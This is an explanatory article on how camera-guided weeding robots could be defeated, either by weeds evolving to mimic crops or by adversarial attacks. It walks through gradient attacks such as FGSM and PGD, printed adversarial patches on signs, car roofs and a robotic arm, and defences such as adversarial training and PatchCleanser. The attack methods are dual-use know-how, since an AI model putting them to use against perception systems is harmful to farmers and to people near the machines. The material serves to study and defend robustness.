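Nobody appears to have reported a weed population that evolved to look like its crop under camera-guided weeding. McIntosh (2024) says that camera-guided sprayers were already working in Australian crops. The mimics he names are barnyardgrass in rice, johnsongrass in sorghum, and wild relatives of maize in maize, all older cases that he does not attribute to cameras.

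This is weak evidence that mimicry will not happen. The first commercial LaserWeeders reached farms in 2022, so an annual weed has had about five generations since then. Even at the greenhouse rate, with no outside pollen and no buried seed, five generations would move ryegrass only 21 or 22 points towards wheat on the invented scale. A farmer who found a few more surviving weeds than usual would have good reason to suspect dust, poor aim or bad timing first.

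A proper search would resemble the study of Chinese barnyardgrass. Researchers would collect weed seed from fields with several years of camera-guided weeding and from similar fields without it, grow both sets side by side, and check which seedlings the machine's model mistakes for crop. If the two sets differed in size or emergence date but not in likeness to the crop, that would suggest the weeds were evading the machine in some way other than mimicry.

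### Retraining on the survivors

The usual answer to worries about weeds becoming resistant to automated weeders is that engineers can change the software. UC Weed Science, a University of California blog, contrasts this easily updated software with the "fixed molecule" of a herbicide, and lists weed resistance as less likely with automation.

To retrain the classifier, someone would find the ryegrass plants that survived, label their photographs as weeds and add them to the training set. Engineers would then adjust the model until it classified these plants correctly. Coleman and colleagues describe labelling tools that focus on a model's mistakes and low-confidence areas, which improves the model more efficiently than labelling photographs at random. After such an update, the appearance that protected ryegrass last year may no longer do so, and selection would then favour a different one.

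Labelling is the weak point. Coleman and colleagues cite an error rate of 12% even among trained plant consultants, and mimics are the seedlings people are most likely to mislabel. If labellers mark a wheat-like ryegrass as wheat, retraining teaches the model to classify it as a crop to be spared. Comont, who is building a similar library of blackgrass and wheat images, calls accurate and quick labelling the real bottleneck. Labellers could record the position of doubtful seedlings, wait until they flower, when ryegrass is easy to tell from wheat, and then label the early photographs. This takes most of a season, which is about as long as ryegrass needs to produce its next generation.

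Retraining also works only while the ryegrass and wheat still look different. With each round, selection makes another wheat-like feature common in the ryegrass, leaving the model fewer features to tell them apart. If the seedlings of the two species became indistinguishable in the photographs, retraining could not separate them, and the engineers could reduce escapes only by accepting more crop hits.

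### Varying the models

A farmer could instead alternate between two models, one each season. Ryegrass lives for one season, so each generation would face a different model from its parents. A quirk that fools only one model would help in alternate years and might be a disadvantage in the others. A real resemblance to wheat would help every year because it fools both. Alternating models therefore seems a good defence against quirks that fool one model, but a poor one against real resemblance to wheat.

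A stricter approach is to run both models at once and treat any plant that either one classifies as a weed. A weed then escapes only if both models mistake it for wheat, but the machine also treats more wheat by mistake. If each model wrongly flags 1% of wheat plants and they flag different ones, the machine treats 2%. The benefit also shrinks if the models miss the same weeds, as two models trained on the same photographs may well do.

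### Two tools, one algorithm

Combining control methods is the standard advice for delaying herbicide resistance, and Coleman extends it to camera-guided weed control. But if the same algorithm guides both precision tillage and a precision sprayer, he told GROW, "the algorithm is making the selection in both instances". A weed that the model mistakes for wheat therefore escapes both the blade and the herbicide.

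The second tool can make matters worse. Suppose the model mistakes 50 of 1,000 ryegrass seedlings for wheat, and each tool kills 95% of the plants it reaches, independently of the other.

| Method | Look-alikes that survive, of 50 | Other ryegrass that survives, of 950 | Look-alikes among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided sprayer | 50 | 47.5 | 51% |
| Guided sprayer and guided hoe, same model | 50 | 2.4 | 95% |
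| Guided sprayer and herbicide over the whole field | 2.5 | 2.4 | 51% |

The guided hoe spares every look-alike and removes the ordinary plants that would have competed and bred with them. The farmer would still judge it a success, because it nearly halves the number of weeds. Spraying herbicide over the whole field kills look-alikes and ordinary plants at the same rate. The share of look-alikes therefore stays at 51%, where the guided sprayer left it, but their number falls from 50 to 2.5, and they return less seed to the soil.

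Using an unguided weeding method alongside the camera reduces the number of wheat-like ryegrass plants that can pass on the resemblance, but those plants keep their advantage over other ryegrass. The reduction helps considerably in a small population, where chance can eliminate a rare type. The farmer could remove the advantage for a season only by not using the camera at all.

Growers may end up combining methods anyway, since both guests on War Against Weeds say that laser weeding is not enough on its own. Besançon expects that growers may still need a residual herbicide, which acts on seedlings as they emerge, because too many weeds can overwhelm the machine. The herbicide works regardless of leaf shape, though it selects for weeds that resist it. Changing crops would also help, because ryegrass that looks like wheat is still easy to tell from canola, which has broad leaves. The resemblance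 would not protect the ryegrass that year, and any disadvantage it brings would select against the plant.

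## Small pixel changes that defeat weed and leaf classifiers

A person who can edit a photograph before the model receives it can reverse the classification in seconds with a change too small for anyone to notice, whereas ryegrass needs many generations to evolve leaves and stems that resemble wheat's. Szegedy and colleagues first explored such changes in 2014. Researchers have since used them against models that identify leaf diseases and, more recently, against a weed classifier whose accuracy fell from more than 90% to almost zero.

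### How tiny changes add up

Many classifiers take a digital photograph as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).

The simplest kind of model is linear, which means it multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Here the total is the log-odds of weed, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of weed to the probability of crop. Log-odds of 0 mean that weed and crop are equally likely, and positive log-odds mean that weed is more likely. A seedling with log-odds of 1.2 has a weed probability of 0.77.

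Now let an attacker change each value by at most 0.01, which is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker darkens every value that has a positive weight and brightens every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the total the same way. If the weights average 0.001 in absolute size, the shift is

0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.5.

Changing one pixel value typically moves the log-odds that the seedling is a weed by only 0.00001, but all the changes together lower them from 1.2 to −0.3. The weed probability drops to 0.43, so a machine with a threshold of 0.5 leaves the seedling alone.

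Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because most of them cancel out. If every weight is 0.001 in size and each value moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.004, which is nearly 400 times smaller than the attacker's shift. Faint camera noise therefore rarely reverses a classification, even when it alters each pixel as much as an attack would.

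The machine's threshold affects which error is easier to cause. If a machine treats only plants with a weed score above 0.9, a shift of 1.5 lowers the pigweed's score from 0.93 to about 0.75, so the machine leaves it untreated. To make the same machine treat a crop plant with a weed score of 0.07, the attacker would need a shift of about 4.8, about three times as large.

### Searching for the most harmful change

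Real image models are not linear, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others. The attacker has to solve a more general problem:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, with no entry of δ larger than ε in absolute size.

Here x is the photograph, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and δ the change. ε is the most that any one value may change. J is the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct class. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, the seedling's loss rises from 0.26 to 0.85.

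Engineers train a model by adjusting its weights, θ, to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the photograph's pixels to increase it. Both use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight or pixel value. A white-box attacker has the weights and can calculate the gradient directly.

The quickest method takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it as the fast gradient sign method:

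x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Each value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is exactly the calculation above for a linear model, but only an approximation for other models. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) nevertheless describes it as the most widely used test of this kind.

One long step can go wrong because the gradient is accurate only close to the point where the attacker calculated it. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes many short steps instead:

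1. Start from a random point within ε of the original photograph.
2. Calculate the gradient for the image as it now stands.
3. Move every value a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring back any value that has gone further than ε from the original, or outside the range of possible brightness.
5. Repeat from the second step, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the bound is 8 brightness levels out of 255 and each step is 2. A value that was 100 in the original may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient makes each step darken the pixel, it reaches 93 after five steps. The sixth would take it to 91, so the attack sets it to 92.

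Madry and colleagues argued that PGD, run from several random starting points, is close to the strongest attack possible with gradients alone. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), this argument made PGD the standard reference attack for cases where each pixel can change only by a limited amount.

### Attacks on leaf-disease classifiers

Research on these attacks in agriculture began with plant diseases. In *A Study of Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Identification*, Luo, Li and Zheng (2021) presented what they believed was the first study of such attacks on plant-disease models. They used 3,171 photographs of apple leaves, 1,645 showing healthy leaves and the rest showing scab, black rot or cedar apple rust. They took four standard networks already trained to recognise everyday objects and trained them further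 on the leaf photographs. Before any attack, every network labelled at least 99.67% of the test photographs correctly.

The team then attacked a random half of the test photographs, with bounds from 0.2 to 4 brightness levels out of 255. Accuracy fell steeply as the bound grew, and the three methods that take repeated steps reduced it more than the one-step method. Because the other half was unchanged, even a perfect attack would have left accuracy at around 50%, so the overall figures understate the effect on the attacked photographs.

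Luo and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise attacked photographs from the activity they produce inside the network. When the attacks changed each pixel by at most one brightness level, the best type of detector was almost always right. It did worse on attacks it had not been trained on. For one network, a detector trained on one repeated-step attack was only 62% accurate on another. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors, though a real attacker who knew about them would try to.

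Two later studies from Guilin University of Technology used PlantVillage, the free collection of labelled leaf photographs that had also supplied the apple leaves. *Plant Disease Classification and Adversarial Attack Using SimAM-EfficientNet and GP-MI-FGSM* (You, Lu and Tang, 2023) describes an attack that raised a classifier's error rate from under 1% to 87.6%. *Plant Disease Classification and Adversarial Attack based CL-CondenseNetV2 and WT-MI-FGSM* (Li and Lu, 2023) describes an attack on five networks that sort leaves into 38 classes. The attack takes ten steps and uses momentum, so each step keeps part of the direction of earlier ones. It reduced the networks' accuracy from 98.2–99.5% to 0.6–10.2%.

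Li and Lu write that the human eye can hardly detect their changes, but they set ε at 0.3. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 76 brightness levels, which anyone would see. However, they had first standardised the photographs, which includes dividing the pixel values by their standard deviation. If ε applies to the standardised values, it probably comes to about 17 levels, which is still four times the largest bound in the apple study.

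Echim, Tăiatu and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability-Driven Leaf Disease Classification Using Adversarial Training and Knowledge Distillation*, compared eight attacks on one fairly small network. Their dataset had 55,448 photographs in 39 classes, one of which contained landmarks with no leaves. The network was 97.75% accurate on ordinary photographs. The mildest attack cut this to 18.58%, PGD to 0.51% and a repeated-step attack with momentum to 0.11%. They don't state the limit on pixel changes, so the differences between attacks are more informative than the size of the drop in accuracy.

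All these models worked on labelled leaf images from a standard collection, where near-perfect accuracy is normal. Recognising plants from a camera moving over a field is harder, even without an attack.

### A weed classifier under attack

In 2025, Boyang Deng and Yuzhen Lu of Michigan State University tested a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, that they had trained on ten weed classes. It labelled 92.86% of the test images correctly without an attack and 0.05% under attack.

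Accuracy fell to 0.05%, which means the attack moved nearly every image into a wrong class. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would score about 10%, and accuracy should have ended up near that level if the attack had only hidden the differences between the weeds.

Such a large drop in accuracy is not unusual. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, found that nearly all models without special protection fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The weed classifier's drop therefore doesn't suggest that weeds are especially hard to recognise or that Deng and Lu built a poor model. Accuracy under attack also depends on the attack method and the limit on pixel changes, so the 0.05% figure alone isn't enough to rank this classifier against the leaf-disease models.

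Some wrong labels would not matter on a farm. A sprayer that treats all weeds with the same herbicide will still spray a weed that its model mistakes for another weed. To prevent a weed from being sprayed, the attacker has to make the model label it "crop" or lower the model's confidence below the threshold. Luo and colleagues point out that, with many classes, causing one particular wrong answer is harder than causing any wrong answer. This difference disappears when the only classes are crop and weed.

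### Training on attacked images

The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. Madry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier, with the same bound ε. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model trains on the worst version of each photograph that the attack can find. In practice, the software attacks a batch of photographs, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered versions, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights. A ten-step attack makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation, because each step takes about as much as one ordinary training update.

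Deng and Lu's adversarially trained model labelled 68.54% of the images correctly under attack, up from 0.05%. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 10.37 percentage points to 82.49%.

An invented example shows why adversarial training might reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose leaf width identifies a weed correctly 85% of the time, and a faint surface texture does so 95% of the time. An ordinary model that relied entirely on the texture would be 95% accurate. If an attacker could change the texture within the bound but could not alter the leaf width, the model's accuracy under attack would be zero. Adversarial training would shift the model from the texture, which is informative but can be forged, to leaf width, making it 85% accurate with or without the attack.

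Real networks combine many such features. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) found in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that early in adversarial training, a model learns more features that several classes share. Narrow leaves might be one such feature in weeds, since many grasses have them. If training goes on too long, the model relies more on features specific to one class, and its resistance to attacks on new images declines. Engineers therefore have to choose when to stop, and they can't judge this from accuracy on the training images.

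A weak test can also make a defence look better than it is. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* describes how Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, which they devised. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight.

Several plant studies give reason for similar caution:

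- Li and Lu added attacked images to their training set and saw ordinary accuracy rise from 99.45% to 99.71%. They conclude that the model became more robust, but they report no accuracy under a fresh attack. The extra images may simply have worked as more training data.
- Bappi, Shakhakarmi and colleagues, in *Multi-Scale Convolutional Reconstruction Defense*, use a second network to rebuild each photograph before classifying it. At a bound of 8 levels out of 255, accuracy was 69.56% under PGD and 71.12% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD, so it should normally do at least as much damage. They also describe altering the images first and rebuilding them afterwards. An attacker who knew about the second network would calculate gradients through both.
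- *CottonLeafVision* (2026) reports 98.33% accuracy with ε at 0 and 99.06% at 0.2. For any one model, accuracy under the worst possible attack can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because leaving the photograph alone is among the attacker's options. Either these figures come from separately trained models, or the test was not a worst case. In *An Ensemble Deep Learning Approach for Reliable and Scalable Lemon Leaf Disease Classification* (2026), accuracy fell from 99.62% to 45.14% over the same range.

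### What ten points would cost in a field

Adversarial training raised the error rate of Deng and Lu's model on ordinary images from 7.14% to 17.51%. In a hectare with 1,000 weeds and 60,000 lettuces, about 104 more weeds would escape if the extra errors were all weeds mistaken for crop. If the same extra error rate applied to the lettuces, the machine's laser or hoe would hit about 6,200 more of them, more than growers would be likely to accept.

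These figures are rough upper limits, because many of the extra mistakes in a ten-weed test must be confusions between weeds, and a farmer could raise the threshold to spare more lettuces. But the loss would occur on every pass, even if no one attacked the machine.

Let q be the share of images that someone attacks. The ordinary model's accuracy, in per cent, is then 92.86(1 − q) + 0.05q, and the adversarially trained model's is 82.49(1 − q) + 68.54q. The two are equal when q is about 0.13, so if all errors are equally serious, adversarial training is worthwhile only when more than about 13% of the images are attacked. The same calculation gives quite different thresholds for three of the attacks that Echim and colleagues tried. In each case they trained and tested the model with the same attack.

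| Study and attack | Ordinary model: normal / attacked images | Adversarially trained model: normal / attacked images | Share of attacked images at which training pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and Lu, ten weeds | 92.86% / 0.05% | 82.49% / 68.54% | 13% |
| Echim and colleagues, PGD | 97.75% / 0.51% | 83.52% / 51.31% | 22% |
| Echim and colleagues, repeated steps with momentum | 97.75% / 0.11% | 77.17% / 51.29% | 29% |
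| Echim and colleagues, repeated steps without a random start | 97.75% / 10.95% | 94.70% / 83.46% | 4% |

Echim and colleagues rate the method in the last row the best of the eight, but it was trained and tested against one of the milder attacks. That attack left the ordinary model with 10.95% accuracy, while PGD left it with 0.51%. Training against a mild attack and then testing with the same one would naturally produce good figures. They leave the obvious check, testing each model against the other attacks, for later work.

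Average accuracy may also hide larger losses in some classes. In the leaf study, some classes had about 100 photographs and others more than 5,500. PGD training lowered ordinary accuracy by 14 points but macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, by 23, so the rarer classes probably lost the most. If weed models behave the same way, recognition would worsen most for uncommon weeds, including any resistant species that had just arrived in a district.

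By these figures, adversarial training makes a machine perform worse if nobody attacks it. A farmer might still want it as a precaution, because an attacker could target one farm and alter every image there.

### Who could change the pixels

These attacks require a lot of access. The attacker must have the exact photograph and either know the model's weights or have a similar model to work from. After the camera takes the photograph, the attacker must replace it with the altered copy before the model processes it.

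Such an attack is conceivable against some plant-disease services. Luo and colleagues considered an attacker who intercepts leaf photographs that farmers upload from their phones. They also note that many plant models start from networks that anyone can download, which gives the attacker a starting point for working out the model's weights.

A weeding machine that runs its model on board doesn't send its photographs over a network before acting, so an attacker can't alter them there. Someone who could alter them inside the machine's computer could probably open or close the nozzles directly. The one advantage of changing pixels instead would be that the stored photographs would look normal to anyone who investigated afterwards, which seems a small gain for so much work.

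A weed can't make one pixel in a camera's image slightly brighter and the next slightly darker, or keep such a pattern in place as the camera moves. A sprayer travelling at 15 miles per hour with a camera that takes 30 frames a second moves about 22 centimetres between frames, so a pattern calculated for one frame would not line up with the next. Wind and passing cloud would also alter most pixels by more than the attack does. A passer-by has nearly the same limits and would have to use something a camera can pick up from a distance, such as a printed pattern, which need not be faint.

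Neither the 0.05% result nor the leaf-disease results show that anyone could disable a weeding robot from the edge of a field, so the objection is correct about the direct threat.

### What the attacks reveal about fragile cues

Researchers who run these tests can reply that the attack is a way to test what the model relies on. If a change too small to see reverses the model's answer, the model must have relied on something other than the leaf's visible shape and colour, which have hardly changed. A cue that fragile might also fail with a new camera or wet leaves.

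Some evidence supports the first half of this reply. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) generated the images that most strongly activate a given unit inside a network. These images contained textures people could recognise if the network was adversarially trained, but not if it was trained normally. *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (2022) separated a network's features into those that survive an attack and those that don't, and tested whether the fragile ones could predict the wrong labels that attacks produce. In the leaf study, maps of the image regions behind a decision showed that a one-step attack drew the network's focus away from the diseased part of a leaf, but Echim and colleagues give only one example, which may not be typical.

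The second half of the argument, that fragility under attack predicts failure in the field, is much weaker. In the linear example, the attacker's changes shifted the log-odds by 1.5, while random changes of the same size shifted them by only 0.004, so the model would have worked well with a noisy camera. It also didn't rely on a single bad cue, but added up 150,528 faint cues, each of which might have been a real property of the plants. Moreover, nearly every ordinary model fails when attacked, so the test can't identify which ones will do badly on a new farm.

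A model can do well on the test and still rely on the wrong cue. *Weed Detection in Challenging Field Conditions* (2025) describes weed models that learned to associate strong shadows with vegetation. A shadow differs from sunlit soil by dozens of brightness levels, so a change of 8 levels could not create or remove one. Adversarial training might even encourage a model to use shadows, because they are hard to fake within the bound.

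Crop mimicry also falls outside the bound. When a ryegrass leaf grows slightly wider, a strip of pixels along its edge changes from soil brown to green. Few pixels change, but each changes by far more than ε, so the 68.54% accuracy does not apply to such images. Adversarial training could still help if it made a model ignore quirks of texture and rely on plant shape, because a weed would then have to resemble the crop more closely to escape detection. Nobody seems to have tested this, but one way would be to train the same wheat-and-ryegrass classifier with and without adversarial training and compare how often each mistakes Coleman's selected plants for wheat.

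Deng and Lu (2026) have since tried another route to a robust model in *DINOv3 Meets YOLO26 for Weed Detection in Vegetable Crops*. They say a shortage of large labelled image collections has held back vegetable weeding. They gathered 618,642 images of crops and weeds from different sources, filtered them down to 199,388, and used those to adapt a small version of DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, which they then built into a weed detector. More varied photographs expose a model to real differences in plants and lighting, most of which are far larger than any change allowed in the pixel attacks.

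## Printed patterns and altered objects that deceive cameras

An attacker who can't access the image file can still put something in front of the camera, such as a printed pattern. The pattern can be as bold as the attacker likes, provided it stays within a small area of the scene. Researchers have used such patterns against models that recognise household objects, road signs and cars. Nobody appears to have published a physical attack on a crop or weed detector, so any estimate of the risk to weeding robots must be based on those other cases.

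### Averaging over viewing conditions

A pattern that fools a model in one photograph often fails in another. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* that early researchers printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that the attack had weakened. Other researchers confirmed that changes in angle and distance also weakened it.

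Anish Athalye and colleagues proposed the usual remedy, which they called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for a pattern that works well on average over many simulated views. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wrote the objective as

p̂ = the p that maximises E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ].

Here p is the pattern, x is a background photograph, l is a location in it, and t is a transformation such as rotation or resizing. A is the photograph with the transformed pattern pasted in, and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. E is the average over random choices of x, l and t.

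Suppose one pattern gives the wanted label a probability of 0.99 in one view out of ten and 0.01 in the other nine, while a second gives it 0.6 in all ten. The average log probability is about −4.1 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so the search selects the second. The logarithm heavily penalises probabilities near zero, which favours patterns that work moderately well from every view.

The method is still in use, for example in *VLAGuard* (2026), a study of robots whose models turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. The conditions in that study include perspective, lighting and mild sensor noise.

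### A toaster and a stop sign

Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and a standard classifier labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker next to the banana, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They argue that a classifier must give one label to a scene that may hold several things, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous one, and that the sticker was more conspicuous to the model than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster was much less effective.

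Brown and colleagues advised keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. It fooled a phone app that they had not designed it for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

In the best-known road-sign experiment, published in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made a model misread stop signs by covering them with a printed poster or adding black and white stickers. According to Du and colleagues, the method sampled both simulated changes and real photographs of the sign from different angles and distances. The sticker beside the banana drew the classifier's single label away from the fruit, whereas the stickers on the stop sign changed the appearance of the sign itself. In a field, the equivalents would be a pattern on the soil beside a weed and a pattern on the weed's leaves.

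### Car roofs seen from above

Du and colleagues tested printed patterns from overhead, which is closer to a weeder's view. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, to find cars in aerial images and designed two patterns to lower its confidence that a car was present. One was a sheet of about one square metre for the car's roof, and the other was a set of three strips to lay on the ground around the car. They filmed a street from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

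In 2026 Woo and Lee, in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of the work for the street. They credit their table of physical results to Du and colleagues, and its figures match the 2021 figures in every row, so the table does not report a new field test.

Du and colleagues also plot how often the detector still found the cars at different thresholds, but both studies mainly report how much confidence it lost:

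| Placement | Pattern pasted into images | Random pattern pasted into images | Printed pattern, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, street | 73% (Woo and Lee) | 29% (Woo and Lee) | 66–80% (Du and colleagues) |
| Ground around the car, street | 86% (Woo and Lee) | 21% (Woo and Lee) | 25–57% (Du and colleagues) |
| Roof, car park | 88% (Du and colleagues) | 51% (Du and colleagues) | 25–79% (Du and colleagues) |

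The digital and physical figures come from slightly different averages, so small gaps between them mean little. The ground strips, however, performed best in the digital tests and worst on the street. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips need an exact position relative to the car, so small placement errors and changes of viewpoint make them less effective, whereas a sheet on the roof moves with the car.

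Lower confidence doesn't always hide an object. If a car normally scores 0.9, the printed pattern with the weakest effect lowers its score to about 0.67, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports it. A weeder that acts only when its confidence is above 0.9, as in the earlier nine-to-one example, would be much easier to stop.

Woo and Lee report average precision, a standard measure that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many false alarms it raises. It was 56% with bare roofs, 20% with a random pattern on each roof and 6% with the designed pattern. Covering the roofs with random colourful patterns therefore caused about 70% of the drop that the designed pattern caused. The printed tests had no random pattern for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the physical effect came from the design.

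Both studies conclude that adding simulated rain, fog and snow to the design process doesn't help the attacker, but Woo and Lee's figures are mixed. Roof patterns designed with simulated weather reduced detection confidence by less (54% against 73%) but left a lower average precision (4.1% against 6.0%), and the same was true of the other two placements they tried.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes another overhead test, in which printed patches in a desert were "entirely ineffective", and concludes that the real-world threat may be overstated. Du and colleagues designed each pattern on hundreds of pictures of the same street or car park where they later tested it, with only three cars, which may partly explain the difference. An attacker could photograph a particular field in the same way, but the plants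 in it would look different a week later.

### A robotic arm that closed on the wrong place

A weeding robot must locate a plant as well as identify it. *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (Jia, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) showed that a printed patch can cause errors in the estimated location, and that these errors can affect the machine's movement.

They used a UR10e, an industrial arm made to work beside people, with a gripper and a camera on the end. Its task was to take a card from a person's hand:

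1. The camera sends video to a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cards.
2. The detector passes the coordinates of the card's centre to a control program.
3. While the coordinates keep changing, the arm follows the card.
4. When they have stayed the same for two seconds, the gripper closes at that position.

The attackers could read the detector's parameters and the control program but could not change either; they could only stick a patch on the card. In half the trials they tried to make the arm miss the card, and in the other half they tried to make it close on the person's hand. The second aim is harder because the detector has to keep reporting a card at one particular wrong place until the two seconds are up.

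| Aim | Stored images (30) | Real arm (20 trials each) |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong location | 100% | 90% |
| The person's hand | 23% | 25% |

In the 15 trials where the gripper was meant to hit the hand but missed, it still closed away from the card. The attack succeeded in 57.5% of all 40 trials, a rate Jia and colleagues consider very high for safety. Even a 25% success rate would be alarming in a machine that works around people.

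The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks because any movement of the reported centre on stored images counted as a success. The smallest movement was half a pixel. The average was 445 pixels in images 2,000 pixels wide, but that includes images where the detector found no card and returned a corner of the picture instead. The trials on the real arm are better evidence because success depended on what the gripper did, but none of them used an ordinary sticker for comparison.

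Sometimes the gripper failed even though the detector drew its box correctly. Jia and colleagues suspect that the patch made successive predictions jump about, so the position was never steady enough to act on. An attacker who only wants a machine to do nothing may therefore not need to control its output.

A laser weeder has less room for error than a gripper. If an image 2,000 pixels wide covers 50 centimetres of ground, an error of 20 pixels moves the aim by 5 millimetres. Some weeds in the Rutgers trials grew that close to crop seedlings, so the laser could burn the crop even if the model labelled every plant correctly.

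Robots that use newer kinds of models are also vulnerable. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that two printed patches disrupted a real robot's handling of objects. In simulation, the same patch disrupted the handling of whichever object the researchers placed it with, and it also worked on models they had not used to design it.

### What would change over a crop row

Some features of a weeding machine would make the attacker's job easier. Its cameras point down from a nearly constant height, so a pattern has to work over a much narrower range of distances and angles than one on a road sign. If the machine has its own lamps and a hood to keep out the sun, the lighting varies less too. Engineers control these conditions to help the model, but this also leaves the attacker with fewer variations to average over when designing a pattern.

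Motion blur caused by speed would weaken many patterns. *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* (2025) tested patches that hide vehicles from drones by adding simulated motion blur to stored images. As the blur rose from 1 to 8 on the study's scale, an ordinary patch's success rate fell from 87.6% to 42.3%. The rate for a patch designed to withstand blur fell from 87.9% to 61.8%, a smaller drop partly because the patch used broad areas of colour instead of fine detail.

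A camera that can identify small weeds from a fast-moving sprayer can probably capture a printed pattern clearly too. At 15 miles per hour, a sprayer moves 6.7 millimetres in a thousandth of a second. If each pixel covers a millimetre of ground, an exposure that long smears the image by about seven pixels. That would blur small seedlings as well, so manufacturers have good reason to use much shorter exposures. At a ten-thousandth of a second, the smear is less than a pixel.

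The plants are a bigger obstacle. A sheet of paper lies flat on a car's smooth, rigid roof. If a car covers about eight square metres from above, the roof pattern took up roughly an eighth of it. The same share of a 3-inch pigweed would be a square about 2.7 centimetres wide, which would have to stay flat on leaves that bend, grow and overlap. A new leaf might cover it within days. A pattern on the soil avoids this problem but resembles the strips around the car, which lost much of their effect outdoors. Rain would dirty either kind of pattern by splashing soil onto it.

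A patch's effect would probably also be local. Brown and colleagues expected that a toaster sticker in front of a detector would produce one false toaster without affecting the rest of the picture. Jin and Han's bok choy system classifies each cell of a photograph separately, so a pattern in one cell can't affect the label of the next. An attacker would need patterns all over a field to damage it.

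### An attacker in the field

Suppose someone wants a laser weeder to destroy 1% of the 60,000 lettuces on a hectare. If each pattern affects one plant, that takes at least 600 patterns, and placing 600 at a minute each takes ten hours. The same person could destroy 600 lettuces with a hoe in 50 minutes, at five seconds a plant, without knowing anything about image models.

The attacker would also need the model, or something close to it. The attacks by Du and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues both assumed full knowledge of the detector. An outsider might buy or hire the same machine and try to extract its model, or train a substitute on public photographs and hope that the pattern also works on the real one. Evidence that patterns transfer between models is mixed. The patches in *One Patch, Many Policies* did work on unfamiliar models, but *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch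 Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) found limited transfer even among five sizes of the same detector, YOLOv5. Individual weeders may also differ, since LaserWeeder operators can change a machine's behaviour with a few photographs of their own.

Ordinary sabotage would probably serve almost any motive better than printed patterns, which are slow to place and visible to anyone walking the rows. Their main advantage is that the farmer might blame the robot's manufacturer for the damage until someone found a pattern. Someone who was in a dispute with the manufacturer or wanted to embarrass it might try using patterns, though a single staged failure would be enough for that.

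Crop damage from deliberately placed patterns seems a remote risk compared with injury to people. Du and colleagues mention earlier work in which a printed cardboard sheet hid the person holding it from a detector. If a driverless weeder relied on a camera alone to stop for people, one such pattern could contribute to a serious injury. The pattern would not have to be deliberate, since the random sheets on the car roofs also hid cars.

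### Masking the picture twice

A defender who doesn't know where the pattern is can cover one part of the picture after another and check whether the answer changes. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) turns this idea into a certified defence. For some images, it provides a proof that no pattern up to a chosen size, anywhere in the picture, can change the model's answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence.

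The defender first chooses the largest pattern to guard against, for example a square of 32 × 32 pixels in an image of 224 × 224, or about 2% of the area. Thirty-six overlapping masks of 64 × 64 pixels, in six rows of six, are enough to ensure that at least one of them covers such a square completely, wherever it is. The defence then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask in turn to the original image and classify the 36 results.
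2. If all 36 answers agree, accept that answer.
3. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority answer. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second one, and classify again.
4. If all the two-mask answers for that first mask agree with its minority answer, accept it. Otherwise discard it and try the next.
5. If no minority answer passes, accept the majority answer from the first round.

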